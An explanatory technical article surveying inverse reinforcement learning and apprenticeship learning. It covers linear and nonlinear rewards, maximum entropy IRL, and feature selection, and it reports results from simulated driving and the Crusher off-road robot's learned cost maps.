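# Nonlinear Rewards and Online Learning Speed in Apprenticeship Learning

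## Learning a reward from demonstrations

Apprenticeship learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer learns from demonstrations to perform a task as well as an expert does. The learner first infers a numerical reward that represents what the expert is trying to achieve, then looks for behaviour that collects as much of that reward as possible. The first step, called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from a known reward and searches for good behaviour. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) describes an early success in which engineers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight and used them to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

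Researchers infer rewards from demonstrations because people find it hard to write them down. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) gave the example of motorway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and much else. Both of them could drive, but neither felt able to state the exact weight of each factor. Engineers in this position tend to adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right, although it is easier to show the machine how to drive.

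### A small driving problem

The standard model of such tasks is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose a car comes up behind a slow lorry in the right lane of a two-lane motorway. The car can be behind the lorry, in the left lane, or back in the right lane with clear road ahead. At each step the driver stays in the lane or changes it. For simplicity, every action has a deterministic result, and one step in the left lane is enough to pass. Each step earns a reward of −1 behind the lorry, −0.2 in the left lane, and 0 on clear road.

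A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Its value is the average total reward from following it, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, overtaking at once has a value of −1 + 0.9 × (−0.2) = −1.18, and staying behind the lorry forever has a value of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. Solving the MDP means finding the policy with the highest value, which here is to overtake at once.

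In IRL, the learner isn't given the reward and must infer it from the driver's behaviour. The idea goes back to Rudolf Kálmán's 1964 work on control theory. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem for MDPs in machine learning, with methods for a learner that knows the expert's whole policy and for one that sees only a finite set of paths. Meanwhile, economists had developed much the same mathematics to infer people's preferences from their choices over time, as Rawat and Rust (2026) show in detail in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

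### Why not copy the actions?

Behavioural cloning is a simpler method that doesn't use a reward. It treats each demonstrated state as an input and the expert's action as the correct answer, and fits a rule from one to the other. Errors compound, because a small mistake takes the car into a state the expert never visited, where the rule has no examples to draw on and another mistake is more likely. The shortfall against the expert can grow with the square of the number of steps, a known result that Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, cite as a drawback of cloning. Replaying the expert's exact path would work no better on a motorway, as Abbeel and Ng pointed out, because the traffic differs on every drive.

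A reward may also carry over to new conditions. Arora and Doshi argue that even slight changes in the environment can make a learned policy unusable, whereas a learner that has the reward can plan a new policy. Their argument depends on the learner having found the right reward, but demonstrations often do not determine which reward is right.

### Linear and nonlinear rewards

Most real tasks have too many states for a learner to estimate a separate reward for each. Designers therefore describe states by features, numbers that each capture one aspect of a state, such as the distance to the nearest car. A linear reward is a weighted sum of the given features:

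R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of k feature values in state s, and w is the list of weights. In the lorry example, φ₁ is 1 behind the lorry and 0 elsewhere, φ₂ is 1 in the left lane and 0 elsewhere, and w = (−1, −0.2).

Because the weights stay fixed along a path, the value of a policy is w·μ, where μ is the policy's feature expectations, the average discounted total of each feature it collects. Overtaking at once gives μ = (1, 0.9) and a value of −1.18, while staying behind gives μ = (10, 0) and a value of −10. A learner whose feature expectations match the expert's therefore does as well as the expert under any weights, and Abbeel and Ng based their algorithm on this fact.

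A linear reward is a weighted sum of features, which can themselves be nonlinear functions of the state. For example, a driver's discomfort might grow as 1/d, where d is the gap to the next car. A linear reward can represent this exactly if the designer supplies 1/d as a feature, but not if the designer supplies only d. Combinations of features raise the same issue. If a short gap matters only at high speed, a weighted sum of "short gap" and "high speed" cannot express this, because each feature adds the same amount regardless of the other. A nonlinear reward, such as a neural network that takes both features as input, can express it, and so can a linear reward with a third feature that equals 1 only when both conditions hold. The case for a nonlinear reward therefore depends a good deal on whether the designer knows enough to supply that third feature.

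Abbeel and Ng named removing the linear assumption as an important open problem. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) later wrote the general case as r = g(f, θ), where f is the list of features, θ the parameters and g any suitable function. When g is a neural network, the linear reward is the smallest case, with one linear output and no hidden layers. Other researchers have tried structured rewards, which have an explicit form such as a logical rule, a state machine or a program.

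### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

A reward of zero in every state is consistent with any behaviour, including the expert's, because every policy then has value zero and is therefore optimal. Ng and Russell treated this ambiguity as a central difficulty of IRL and suggested choosing a reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

Even after the all-zero reward is excluded, different rewards can explain the same demonstrations. In the lorry example, with both weights negative, overtaking at once is optimal whenever w₁ + 0.9w₂ > 10w₁, that is, whenever the penalty for the left lane is less than ten times the penalty for sitting behind the lorry. A driver who always overtakes could therefore have a left-lane weight of −9 or −0.2. If there are two lorries in the way, passing takes two steps in the left lane. Overtaking is still best with a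 weight of −0.2, but with −9 its value falls to about −16.4, and the driver does better to stay behind, which has a value of −10. Two rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well can thus lead to opposite behaviour in a new situation, a problem that later work has studied formally.

### The maximum entropy model

Real experts are also inconsistent, and no single reward may make everything they do optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by giving every path a probability. Many distributions over paths reproduce the expert's average feature totals. They chose the one with the highest entropy, which is the one that adds no preference among paths beyond what the match requires. It has the form

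P(ζ | θ) = exp(R_θ(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where ζ is a path, R_θ(ζ) is its total reward under the parameters θ, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(R_θ(ζ)) over all possible paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. Without discounting, overtaking at once earns −1.2 and waiting one step first earns −2.2, so the model makes the prompt manoeuvre 2.7 times as likely as the delayed one. The all-zero reward now makes all paths equally likely, which is a poor fit to an expert with clear habits.

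An older alternative assigns a probability to each action based on the best reward obtainable after it. Ziebart and colleagues illustrated the problem with this approach using three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. The action-based model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third.

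They tested the model on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using 22 counts of road and turn types as features. The model predicted the most likely route for 7,403 unseen trips, given the start and end of each, and covered at least 90% of the driver's actual route on 53.0% of them. The best action-based version reached 50.8%, and predicting the fastest route reached 43.1%. Learning a reward therefore accounted for most of the gain over the fastest route, and the choice of probability model accounted for a smaller but statistically significant part.

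### Fitting the reward

Training looks for the parameters that make the demonstrations most probable. For m demonstrated paths ζ₁, …, ζ_m, the loss to minimise is the average negative log-likelihood:

L(θ) = log Z(θ) − (1/m) Σᵢ R_θ(ζᵢ)

The derivative of log Z(θ) is the average of ∇R_θ over paths drawn from the model itself, which gives

∇L(θ) = E_learner[∇R_θ(ζ)] − E_expert[∇R_θ(ζ)]

or the learner's expected reward gradient minus the expert's. When the reward is linear, ∇R_θ(ζ) is simply the list of feature totals along the path. If the learner spends more time behind lorries than the expert does, gradient descent lowers the weight on that feature, and training stops when the totals agree. For a neural network, Wulfmeier and colleagues take the difference between the learner's and the expert's visits to each state, and multiply it by the effect of each network parameter on that state's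 reward. Backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients in neural networks, supplies the second factor.

The second derivative shows what a nonlinear reward gives up:

∇²L = Cov_learner[∇R_θ] + E_learner[∇²R_θ] − E_expert[∇²R_θ]

The first term is a covariance, which is never negative in any direction. If the reward is linear in its parameters, ∇²R_θ is zero and only the covariance remains. The loss is then convex, so any minimum that training reaches is as low as any other. With a neural network, the last two terms generally do not cancel and can have either sign. The loss may then have several local minima, and the starting point can determine which one training reaches. Even a convex loss can leave the weights ambiguous. If two features always rise and fall together, only the sum of their weights affects the loss, so many different weights reach the same minimum.

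Ziebart and colleagues state the convexity result for MDPs in which actions have deterministic outcomes. For random outcomes, they used an approximation because the exact model is generally intractable. The result also requires Z(θ) to be finite, which can fail on a road network with loops. Such a network has infinitely many paths, and if the rewards are too close to zero, the number of long paths grows faster than their probabilities shrink. Barnes and colleagues proved that the weights with a finite loss form a convex set when the reward is linear. In practice they still saw large spikes in the loss, which they controlled by carefully choosing starting values, learning rates and stopping rules.

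### Two nested loops

The learner's half of the gradient takes more computation. There are too many paths to list, so the program computes the average by planning. One training step for a maximum entropy model runs as follows.

1. Compute the reward of every state from the current parameters.
2. Work backwards from the goal to find how much exponentiated reward lies ahead of each state, and turn this into action probabilities.
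3. Follow those probabilities forward from the start to get the expected number of visits to each state.
4. Compare these visits with the expert's and update the parameters.

The updates form an outer loop, and steps 2 and 3 form an inner loop that restarts whenever the reward changes. Rawat and Rust estimate that one sweep of basic planning takes on the order of |A||S|² operations, for |S| states and |A| actions. With 10,000 states and five actions, that is about 500 million operations. Each solution takes many sweeps, especially when the discount factor is close to 1, and training may require hundreds of solutions. Policy iteration needs only a few rounds, but each takes on the order of |S|³ operations. Road networks require far less computation than these figures suggest, because each segment leads to only a few others. Even so, Ziebart and colleagues, who had over 300,000 road segments,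 limited training to a smaller class of reasonably good paths to save time.

Solving the planning problem once takes about as much computation with a nonlinear reward as with a linear one, since the planner receives a number for each state either way. But linear rewards allow a shortcut that Rawat and Rust describe from economics. The analyst estimates the expert's policy directly from the data, computes the discounted feature totals under that policy once, and then searches over the weights without planning again. The shortcut loses some precision because errors in the estimated policy carry over into the weights.

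The inner loop also largely determines whether a program can learn online, meaning that it updates the reward as each observation arrives, before the next one does. Arora and Doshi use the word in another sense when they call reinforcement learning an online way to solve an MDP because the learner gathers experience by acting, which is better described as interaction. A program learning from recorded taxi trips can take as long as it needs over each update, but one learning from a driver still at the wheel must finish before the driver's next action, which may not leave enough time for a full inner loop. Researchers since the maximum entropy model have therefore had to consider both what form the reward should take and whether a machine can learn it fast enough to run online.

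## Simulated highway driving: the linear method of Abbeel and Ng

Abbeel and Ng tested linear rewards on a simulated highway, where their program learned five driving styles from two minutes of demonstration each. They also proved limits on how much planning and how many demonstrations the method needs. The proofs assume that the reward is linear, and their usefulness depends on the features that the designer supplies.

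### Why matching the features is enough

Abbeel and Ng assume that the true reward is w*·φ(s), where every feature lies between 0 and 1 and the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1. The learner has the features but not w*. Since a policy's value is w·μ(π), matching the expert's feature expectations μ_E exactly would give the learner the same value as the expert. An exact match is rarely possible, but a close one will do. If μ(π) lies within a distance ε of μ_E, then for every allowed w

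|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second holds because the length ‖w‖₂ cannot exceed the sum of the absolute values of w's entries, which is at most 1. The learner's value is therefore within ε of the expert's whatever the true weights are, so the learner doesn't need to find them. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents the method with this argument.

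The argument fails if the reward is a nonlinear function of the given features, such as when a driver's discomfort is 1/d and the designer supplies only the gap d. One driver keeps a constant gap of 20 metres, while another spends half the time at 10 metres and half at 30. Both average 20 metres, but the first driver's average discomfort is 0.05 and the second's is 0.067, so matching the average gap does not match the average discomfort.

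### Two versions of the algorithm

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm alternates between guessing a reward and finding the best policy for it. The max-margin version runs as follows.

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
3. Stop if t is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for these weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

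Step 2 is a quadratic program. A support vector machine, a standard tool for classification, solves the same problem to find the widest gap between two groups of points.

The projection version replaces step 2 with a short formula. It keeps a weighted average μ̄ of the feature expectations found so far and sets w = μ_E − μ̄. After finding the best policy for w, it moves μ̄ along the line towards that policy's feature expectations and stops at the point nearest to μ_E.

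The lorry example takes two rounds. The expert overtakes at once, so μ_E = (1, 0.9), and the learner starts by staying behind the lorry, so μ̄ = (10, 0). The first weights are (−9, 0.9). They reward the left lane, so the best policy moves there and stays, with feature expectations (1, 9). On the line from (10, 0) to (1, 9), the nearest point to μ_E is (5.05, 4.95), which gives new weights of (−4.05, −4.05). The best policy is now to overtake at once and return to the right lane, as the expert does. The final weights penalise both features equally, although the true reward penalises the lorry five times as heavily as the left lane. As Rawat and Rust note, matching feature expectations is enough for imitation but does not identify the weights.

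The max-margin version returns a list of policies. At least one does nearly as well as the expert under the true reward, but the algorithm does not identify which one. A designer can inspect the policies and choose one, or the program can draw one at random at the start of each drive and follow it throughout. The feature expectations of this mixture are the weighted average of its members', so suitable probabilities bring them within ε of the expert's. The mixture needs at most k + 1 policies. However, it can match the expert on average even if none of its members drives like the expert.

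### How much planning and how many demonstrations?

Both versions stop after at most

n = O( k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)) )

rounds, and each round requires a full solution of the planning problem. Take γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, which is a tenth of the largest total reward possible. For 15 features, the inequality in Abbeel and Ng's proof then gives about 11,000 rounds. In their driving experiment they ran 30.

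*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) brought the theory closer to practice by showing that the projection version is a case of the Frank-Wolfe method. This optimisation method, published in 1956, minimises a function over a convex set by solving a series of linear problems. Here the convex set contains the feature expectations of every possible mixture of policies, and each linear problem is an MDP. Known results for the Frank-Wolfe method remove the logarithm from the bound.

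Zahavy and colleagues then added "away steps", which reduce the probability assigned to earlier policies that no longer help. With them, the number of rounds grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε², though convergence also depends on the shape of the convex set and can be slow. The modified algorithm converged faster in a small gridworld and in a driving simulator.

The expert's feature expectations also have to come from data. Abbeel and Ng proved that the learner comes within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

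m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ)

With γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound for 15 features is 3,000 × ln 600, or about 19,200 demonstrations. If the designer instead supplies every polynomial term of degree up to 3 in 10 state variables, there are 286 features and the bound rises to about 534,000.

Most of that increase comes from the factor k at the front. Abbeel and Ng measure error as a straight-line distance in k dimensions, so the more features there are, the more accurate each total has to be. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire proved a bound without this factor for a different algorithm. When the weights sum to 1, the error in a policy's value cannot exceed the largest error in any single feature total. At the same settings, with exact planning and long enough demonstrations, their bound is about 11,500 for 15 features and 16,800 for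 286. They believe the same analysis applies to the projection algorithm. If so, the figure of 534,000 is high mostly because the proof is loose, and extra features require far fewer demonstrations than it suggests.

### The gridworld and the motorway

Abbeel and Ng first used a 128 by 128 grid, where they could score results against the true reward. They divided the grid into 64 square regions with one feature each, and gave a few randomly chosen regions a positive reward. Each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the learner in a random direction. The two versions of the algorithm converged at similar rates, with projection slightly ahead.

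The learner came close to the expert's performance with only a few demonstrations. A method that copied the expert's action in each state seen in the demonstrations, and acted at random elsewhere, needed far more. Two other methods copied the expert's typical action in each region and never reached the expert's level, because the right action varies within a region. The learner needed even fewer demonstrations when Abbeel and Ng told it which regions had a reward. However, their results are for the best policy in each list the learner returned, and identifying that policy requires the true reward.

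In the driving simulator, the car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. It can steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. Five of the 15 features record the car's position across the road, and the other ten record the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the researchers drove for two minutes, or 1,200 time steps, in each style. Abbeel and Ng ran 30 rounds for each style and chose a policy by inspection. The table gives the percentage of time that the expert and the learned policy spent in four conditions.

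| Style (expert / learned, % of time) | Colliding | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0 / 0.0 | 20.3 / 22.9 | 59.8 / 60.4 | 6.6 / 7.6 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7 / 13.3 | 46.7 / 32.0 | 47.0 / 57.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Right lane nice: leave the road to avoid cars | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 70.6 / 74.5 | 29.1 / 25.5 |
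| Right lane nasty: return to the road to hit cars | 6.0 / 5.7 | 0.3 / 0.0 | 29.1 / 26.7 | 70.6 / 73.3 |
| Middle lane: ignore other cars | 6.0 / 5.4 | 100 / 100 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

The learned policies reproduced each style's most distinctive habits. The largest mismatch is in the nasty style's use of the middle lane, which matters little to a driver trying to hit cars. The weights also look sensible. For the nice style, collisions have a weight of −0.077 and the right lane has 0.032, compared with about 0.008 for each of the other two lanes. Only the differences between the position weights matter, because the car is always in exactly one of the five positions and adding the same number to all five weights would leave the best policy unchanged.

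Abbeel and Ng used one demonstration per style, far fewer than the bound's 19,200. The bound has to hold for every MDP, including ones where an expert's runs vary enormously, while these styles were simple and each drive included many encounters with other cars. The experiment can't confirm the guarantee, however, because the styles had no true reward with which to measure how much value the learner lost, and Abbeel and Ng's own choice of policy contributed to the result.

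### When the features miss part of the reward

Suppose the true reward is w*·φ(s) + e(s), where e(s) is the part that no weighted sum of the features can express. Abbeel and Ng state that the learner then does worse than the expert by at most an extra O(‖e‖∞), where ‖e‖∞ is the largest size of e(s) in any state. Syed and Schapire give this extra term explicitly for their algorithm as 2‖e‖∞/(1−γ). The factor of 2 appears because an error of size ‖e‖∞ at every step can change the value of both the learner's policy and the expert's by up to ‖e‖∞/(1−γ).

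This loss can be large. For example, suppose a penalty of 1 applies only when the gap is short and the speed is high, with one feature for each condition. The best weighted sum gives each feature a weight of −1/3, which leaves an error of 1/3 in three of the four combinations. With γ = 0.9, the guarantee allows an extra loss of about 6.7, when the worst possible total is −10. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the theory guarantees little here. Linear methods can fail badly when the features leave out such combinations, as happened later on a test problem called Objectworld.

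### Doing better than the expert

Matching also has a drawback when the expert is poor, because a learner that reproduces the expert's feature expectations performs only about as well as the expert. Syed and Schapire addressed this by assuming that the designer knows the sign of each feature, so that more of it is never worse. The weights are then non-negative and sum to 1. Their algorithm treats learning as a game in which one player picks the weights that make the learner perform worst relative to the expert, and the other picks the learner's policy.

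1. Give each of the k features the weight 1/k.
2. Find the best policy for the current weights.
3. Shrink the weights of features on which this policy beats the expert relative to the others, and rescale so that they sum to 1.
4. Repeat for T rounds, then return a mixture that gives each policy the probability 1/T.

The number of rounds grows only with log k. The gain over the projection bound is large only when there are many features. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, their formula gives about 11,000 rounds for 15 features, the same as the projection bound. For 286 features it gives about 23,000, while the projection bound rises to 293,000.

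Syed and Schapire compared their algorithm with Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm in a driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove fast and ignored other cars, with 1.1 collisions per second. The projection algorithm matched this rate, while Syed and Schapire's algorithm drove equally fast with 0.5 collisions per second. A second expert drove slowly and tried to crash, with 2.23 collisions per second. The projection algorithm copied that too, but the new algorithm drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. It got the same results without an expert, which suggests that the improvement over the bad driver came from the signs of the features and depended little on the demonstrations. A designer who is unsure of a feature's sign can supply both the feature and its negative, but if every feature has a negative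 copy, the algorithm mimics the expert.

Linear rewards also let the learner skip the repeated planning. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008) carried out an idea that Abbeel and Ng had suggested. Their unknowns are the discounted numbers of times that the learner takes each action in each state. The feature totals are linear in these numbers, as are the constraints that make them consistent with the environment, so a single linear program can find the policy if the transition probabilities are known. With a neural network reward, the program would need a separate constraint for every setting of the network's parameters.

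On a 48 by 48 grid with one feature per cell, the linear program took 11 seconds to reach 95% of the expert's value, compared with about 1,130 seconds for the fastest version of the game method. But it improved less on a poor expert. When the expert cared only about speed and the true weights were random, the linear program scored 8.84, the game method 9.83 and the expert 8.25.

### The open problem and the case for staying linear

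Abbeel and Ng considered the linear assumption fairly mild if the features are rich enough. At the extreme, a weighted sum can represent any reward if every state-action pair has its own feature. Barnes and colleagues later tried something similar on Google Maps, with one weight per road segment. But Abbeel and Ng named both nonlinear rewards and the automatic construction and selection of features as an open problem.

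Rich features are not a complete answer, as the extreme case of one feature per state-action pair shows. Syed and colleagues point out that the feature totals are then the number of visits to each pair, and that the learner has almost no prior information about which policies are better. To match the expert, the learner must reproduce all of these counts. A small set of features helps because it leaves out differences that don't matter, such as which of two identical empty stretches of road the car is on.

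Shi and Knox (2026) still defend linear rewards in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. They credit Ng and Russell with the argument that linear rewards are necessary for feasible computation and generally sufficient, because the features themselves can be nonlinear. They add that linear rewards are easier to interpret. Feasibility is now the weakest of these points, since planning takes about as much computation per solution with a neural network reward as with a linear one. The abstract of Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* presents the linear form more modestly, as an approximation for state spaces that may be infinite.

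Convexity is a stronger argument for a linear reward, and Shi and Knox's method depends on it. The method fits weights by asking a person which of two outcomes is better. Each answer rules out the weights on one side of a flat boundary, so the remaining weights form a convex region. The program can choose each question to cut that region roughly in half, so the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of features. A nonlinear reward would generally produce curved boundaries, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

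Recent theory often assumes linear rewards too. In *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the reward is linear in a set of features, and the learner sees only the expert's feature values, not the states or actions behind them. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) includes a linear model for large populations of interacting agents.

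The designer still has to find the features. Shi and Knox suggest listing the goals of a task and repeatedly asking why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimize time". This works best when people can say what they care about, but people often use demonstrations because they find that difficult.

### Selecting features automatically

A program can also generate candidate features and keep the useful ones. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) starts with each state variable, its square and its products with the other variables. For d variables this gives d + d(d+1)/2 candidates, or 65 for ten variables. Matching the expert's averages for all these features also matches the mean and covariance of the states the expert visits.

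To choose among the candidate features, the program estimates the probability of the expert visiting each part of the state space, then multiplies these probabilities along each demonstration to estimate its probability. Under the maximum entropy model, the logarithm of a path's probability is a constant plus a weighted sum of its feature totals, so the program ranks the candidates by how well they predict that logarithm. It keeps the best ones and fits their weights with maximum entropy IRL. The estimate ignores how the environment moves from one state to the next, so a state can look desirable only because every path has to pass through it.

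Baimukashev and colleagues tested the method on three standard control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and raising a two-link arm (Acrobot). For each task, they used 100 or 200 demonstrations from a program trained on the true reward. The table gives the average true reward over ten test runs, where higher is better.

| Features in the learned reward | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
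|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −467.8 | 8.4 | −500 |
| Chosen by hand | −214.1 | 92.9 | −500 |
| All candidates | −220.8 | 114.7 | −132.3 |
| Selected automatically | −216.8 | 454.9 | −134.6 |
| Benchmark trained on the true reward | −157.0 | 500 | −73.5 |

In all three tasks the reward is a weighted sum of the supplied features, so the differences between the first four rows come from the features alone. The state variables alone fail on all three tasks. Adding squares and products makes a linear reward work well on two tasks, although the pendulum's true reward is a sum of squares, which favours this choice. On CartPole, the full set of candidates scores about a quarter as much as the selected subset, even though it contains every feature in that subset. Baimukashev and colleagues suggest that noise and chance correlations may explain the gap. Features chosen by hand failed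 on two of the three tasks, even after repeated attempts.

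## Off-road robot navigation: cost maps built by boosting

A robot crossing open country has to make choices such as how much dense vegetation to drive through to avoid a small ditch. Its planner uses a cost map, a grid that gives every cell a positive number, and takes the path with the lowest total. A cost is a negative reward, so learning a cost map from demonstrated paths is a form of IRL. The features include colours in a satellite image and the density of laser returns, and few of them relate simply to how hard the ground is to cross. Engineers used to work out that relationship by hand, which took days at each new site. From 2006, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University worked on learning it from demonstrations, first with linear costs and then with some of the earliest nonlinear ones.

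### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, kept the cost linear but gave up matching feature totals. They required the demonstrated path to cost less than every other path between the same two points, by a margin that grows with the difference between the paths:

C(P_E) ≤ C(P) − L(P) for every path P

Here P_E is the demonstrated path and C(P) is the total cost of path P. The loss L(P) measures how far P strays from the demonstration, most simply by counting the cells of P that are not on P_E. The larger this loss, the more the cost of P must exceed the cost of P_E. This margin rules out a cost of zero everywhere. The method also penalises large weights, because otherwise it could meet any margin by scaling up all the costs.

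There are far too many paths to check, but only the one with the lowest C(P) − L(P) matters, since every other path satisfies the constraint if that one does. To find it, the program subtracts the loss from the cost of each cell and runs an ordinary route planner such as A*. Training then reduces

J = C(P_E) − min_P [C(P) − L(P)]

which is zero when the demonstrated path wins by the full margin and positive otherwise. With linear costs, J is convex. Each update lowers the weights of features that are more common on the demonstrated path and raises the weights of those that are more common on the planned path.

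In one experiment, the planner learned a preference from a single path drawn on a satellite image. In a different area, it kept to roads if the demonstrated path had followed a road, and to trees if the path had stayed under them. Ratliff and colleagues also tried behavioural cloning on a map made from laser data. The classifier typically predicted 70–85% of the expert's moves correctly, but the resulting paths matched the demonstrations poorly.

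### From MMPBoost to LEARCH

In *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues (2006) extended the method to nonlinear costs by boosting. Boosting builds a complicated function by adding simple ones, each fitted to correct the errors of the sum so far. Their algorithm, MMPBoost, used simple classifiers or regressors to create new features for the linear method. It had to run the linear method inside every round to keep costs positive, so it converged slowly.

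Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search* (2009), presented a simpler algorithm called LEARCH. It works as follows.

1. Give every cell a cost of 1.
2. For each demonstration, subtract the loss from the cost map and plan the cheapest path.
3. Mark the features of each cell on the planned path with +1, meaning that the cost should rise, and those of each cell on the demonstrated path with −1. Where the paths overlap, the marks cancel.
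4. Train a regressor, such as a linear function or a small neural network, to predict the marks from the features.
5. Add a fraction of the regressor's output to the logarithm of the cost function, and return to step 2.

The regressor extends the marks to ground that neither path crossed. Suppose an expert follows a road for 12 cells when the direct route crosses 8 cells of grass. Each cell starts with a cost of 1, so the planner first crosses the grass. The regressor then learns to output +1 for grass and −1 for road. With a step size of 0.1, each round multiplies the cost of grass by e^0.1 and the cost of road by e^−0.1. After three rounds, the total cost is lower for the road, at 8.9 against 10.8 for the grass. If the loss is 0.5 for each cell off the demonstrated path, the road's total must be lower by 4, which takes two more rounds.

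Planners such as A* need positive costs. The linear method keeps them positive by moving the weights to the nearest allowed values after an update, but this correction is hard to make for an arbitrary function. In LEARCH each update multiplies the cost by a positive number, so the cost stays positive however small it gets. Repeated multiplication also produces a wide range of costs, which suits terrain where a cliff should have a much higher cost than a road.

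Ratliff and colleagues proved that a small enough step in the exact direction of this update always reduces J. In practice, a regressor only approximates that direction, so the guarantee does not cover the algorithm as run. LEARCH adjusts the logarithms of the costs, and J is not convex in these, although it is convex in the costs themselves.

### Linear and boosted maps compared

To show the effect of the exponential, Ratliff and colleagues compared the linear method with LEARCH using linear regressors, which gives a cost of exp(w·φ). The only features were smoothed copies of a greyscale satellite image. The linear method produced nearly uniform costs, so its planner took the shortest path. LEARCH reproduced the expert's behaviour in a test area within six rounds. It also had a lower loss than the linear method on unseen paths when the features included colour and texture.

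The researchers tried several kinds of regressor on overhead data for Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle developed with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. Nonlinear regressors often overfitted, doing better than linear ones on the training paths but worse on new paths. The best approach overall was to use linear regressors in most rounds and occasionally train a small regression tree, whose output became a new feature. Ratliff and colleagues noted that engineers' hand-built cost functions often had a similar form, mostly linear with a few special cases. The linear rounds also combine into a single weighted sum, which is quick to compute on a moving vehicle.

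Silver, Bagnell and Stentz (2010), in *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain*, ran a test that separates the effect of learning from the effect of better features. On a 2 km² site, an expert spent 40 minutes training a classifier to sort the ground into five types and 20 minutes setting a cost for each type. The resulting map had a loss of 0.56 on unseen paths, where 0 means the planned path follows the demonstration exactly. LEARCH reduced the loss to 0.52 with the same five types as features, and to 0.43 with the full set of features. The richer features contributed about twice as much to the reduction as the learning. They also saved time, because they needed no classifier and drawing the example paths took 12 minutes.

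### Crusher in the field

*High Performance Outdoor Navigation from Overhead Data using Imitation Learning* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2008) was the first report on Crusher's learned overhead maps and covered at least 150 km of autonomous driving. LEARCH became the default way to make these maps in 2007 and 2008, and Crusher used them for more than 600 km of driving monitored by the sponsor, on courses of up to 20 km.

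On a site of about 60 km², the learned map had a loss of 0.551 on unseen paths, 18% below the hand-tuned map's 0.675. The researchers also ran Crusher on two courses with each map and used its onboard sensors to score the ground it crossed.

| Course and overhead map | Distance (km) | Average speed (m/s) | Total cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, learned | 6.63 | 2.59 | 11,108 | 23.6 |
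| 1, hand-tuned | 6.49 | 2.38 | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2, learned | 6.01 | 2.32 | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2, hand-tuned | 5.81 | 2.23 | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2, no map | 6.19 | 1.65 | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned maps, Crusher drove slightly further but crossed easier ground, and its total cost was 23% lower on the first course and 15% lower on the second. At one point on the second course, the hand-tuned map led Crusher over worse ground than it met with no map. Crusher drove each course only once per map. The scoring did not favour the learned maps, because it used a separate cost function that engineers had tuned by hand.

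Silver and colleagues then also used LEARCH to replace that onboard cost function. Over three years, engineers had made 145 changes to the original function's structure and more than 300 to its parameters. LEARCH learned a replacement from about 3 km of driving, which took a few hours of human time, although it also benefited from Crusher's existing perception software.

The team compared the hand-tuned function with three learned ones over more than 150 km, with 295 trials each. The hand-tuned function led to about 8 emergency stops for safety and the best learned function to about 9, a difference that was not statistically significant. Crusher's average commanded speed was 5% higher with the learned function. But a function trained with only the long-range planner led to about 16 stops. That planner ignores Crusher's turning limits, and the costs that reproduced the expert's paths with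 it were too low to keep the real vehicle away from obstacles. A learned cost function may therefore carry over to new terrain but not to a different planner.

### One planner call per example per round

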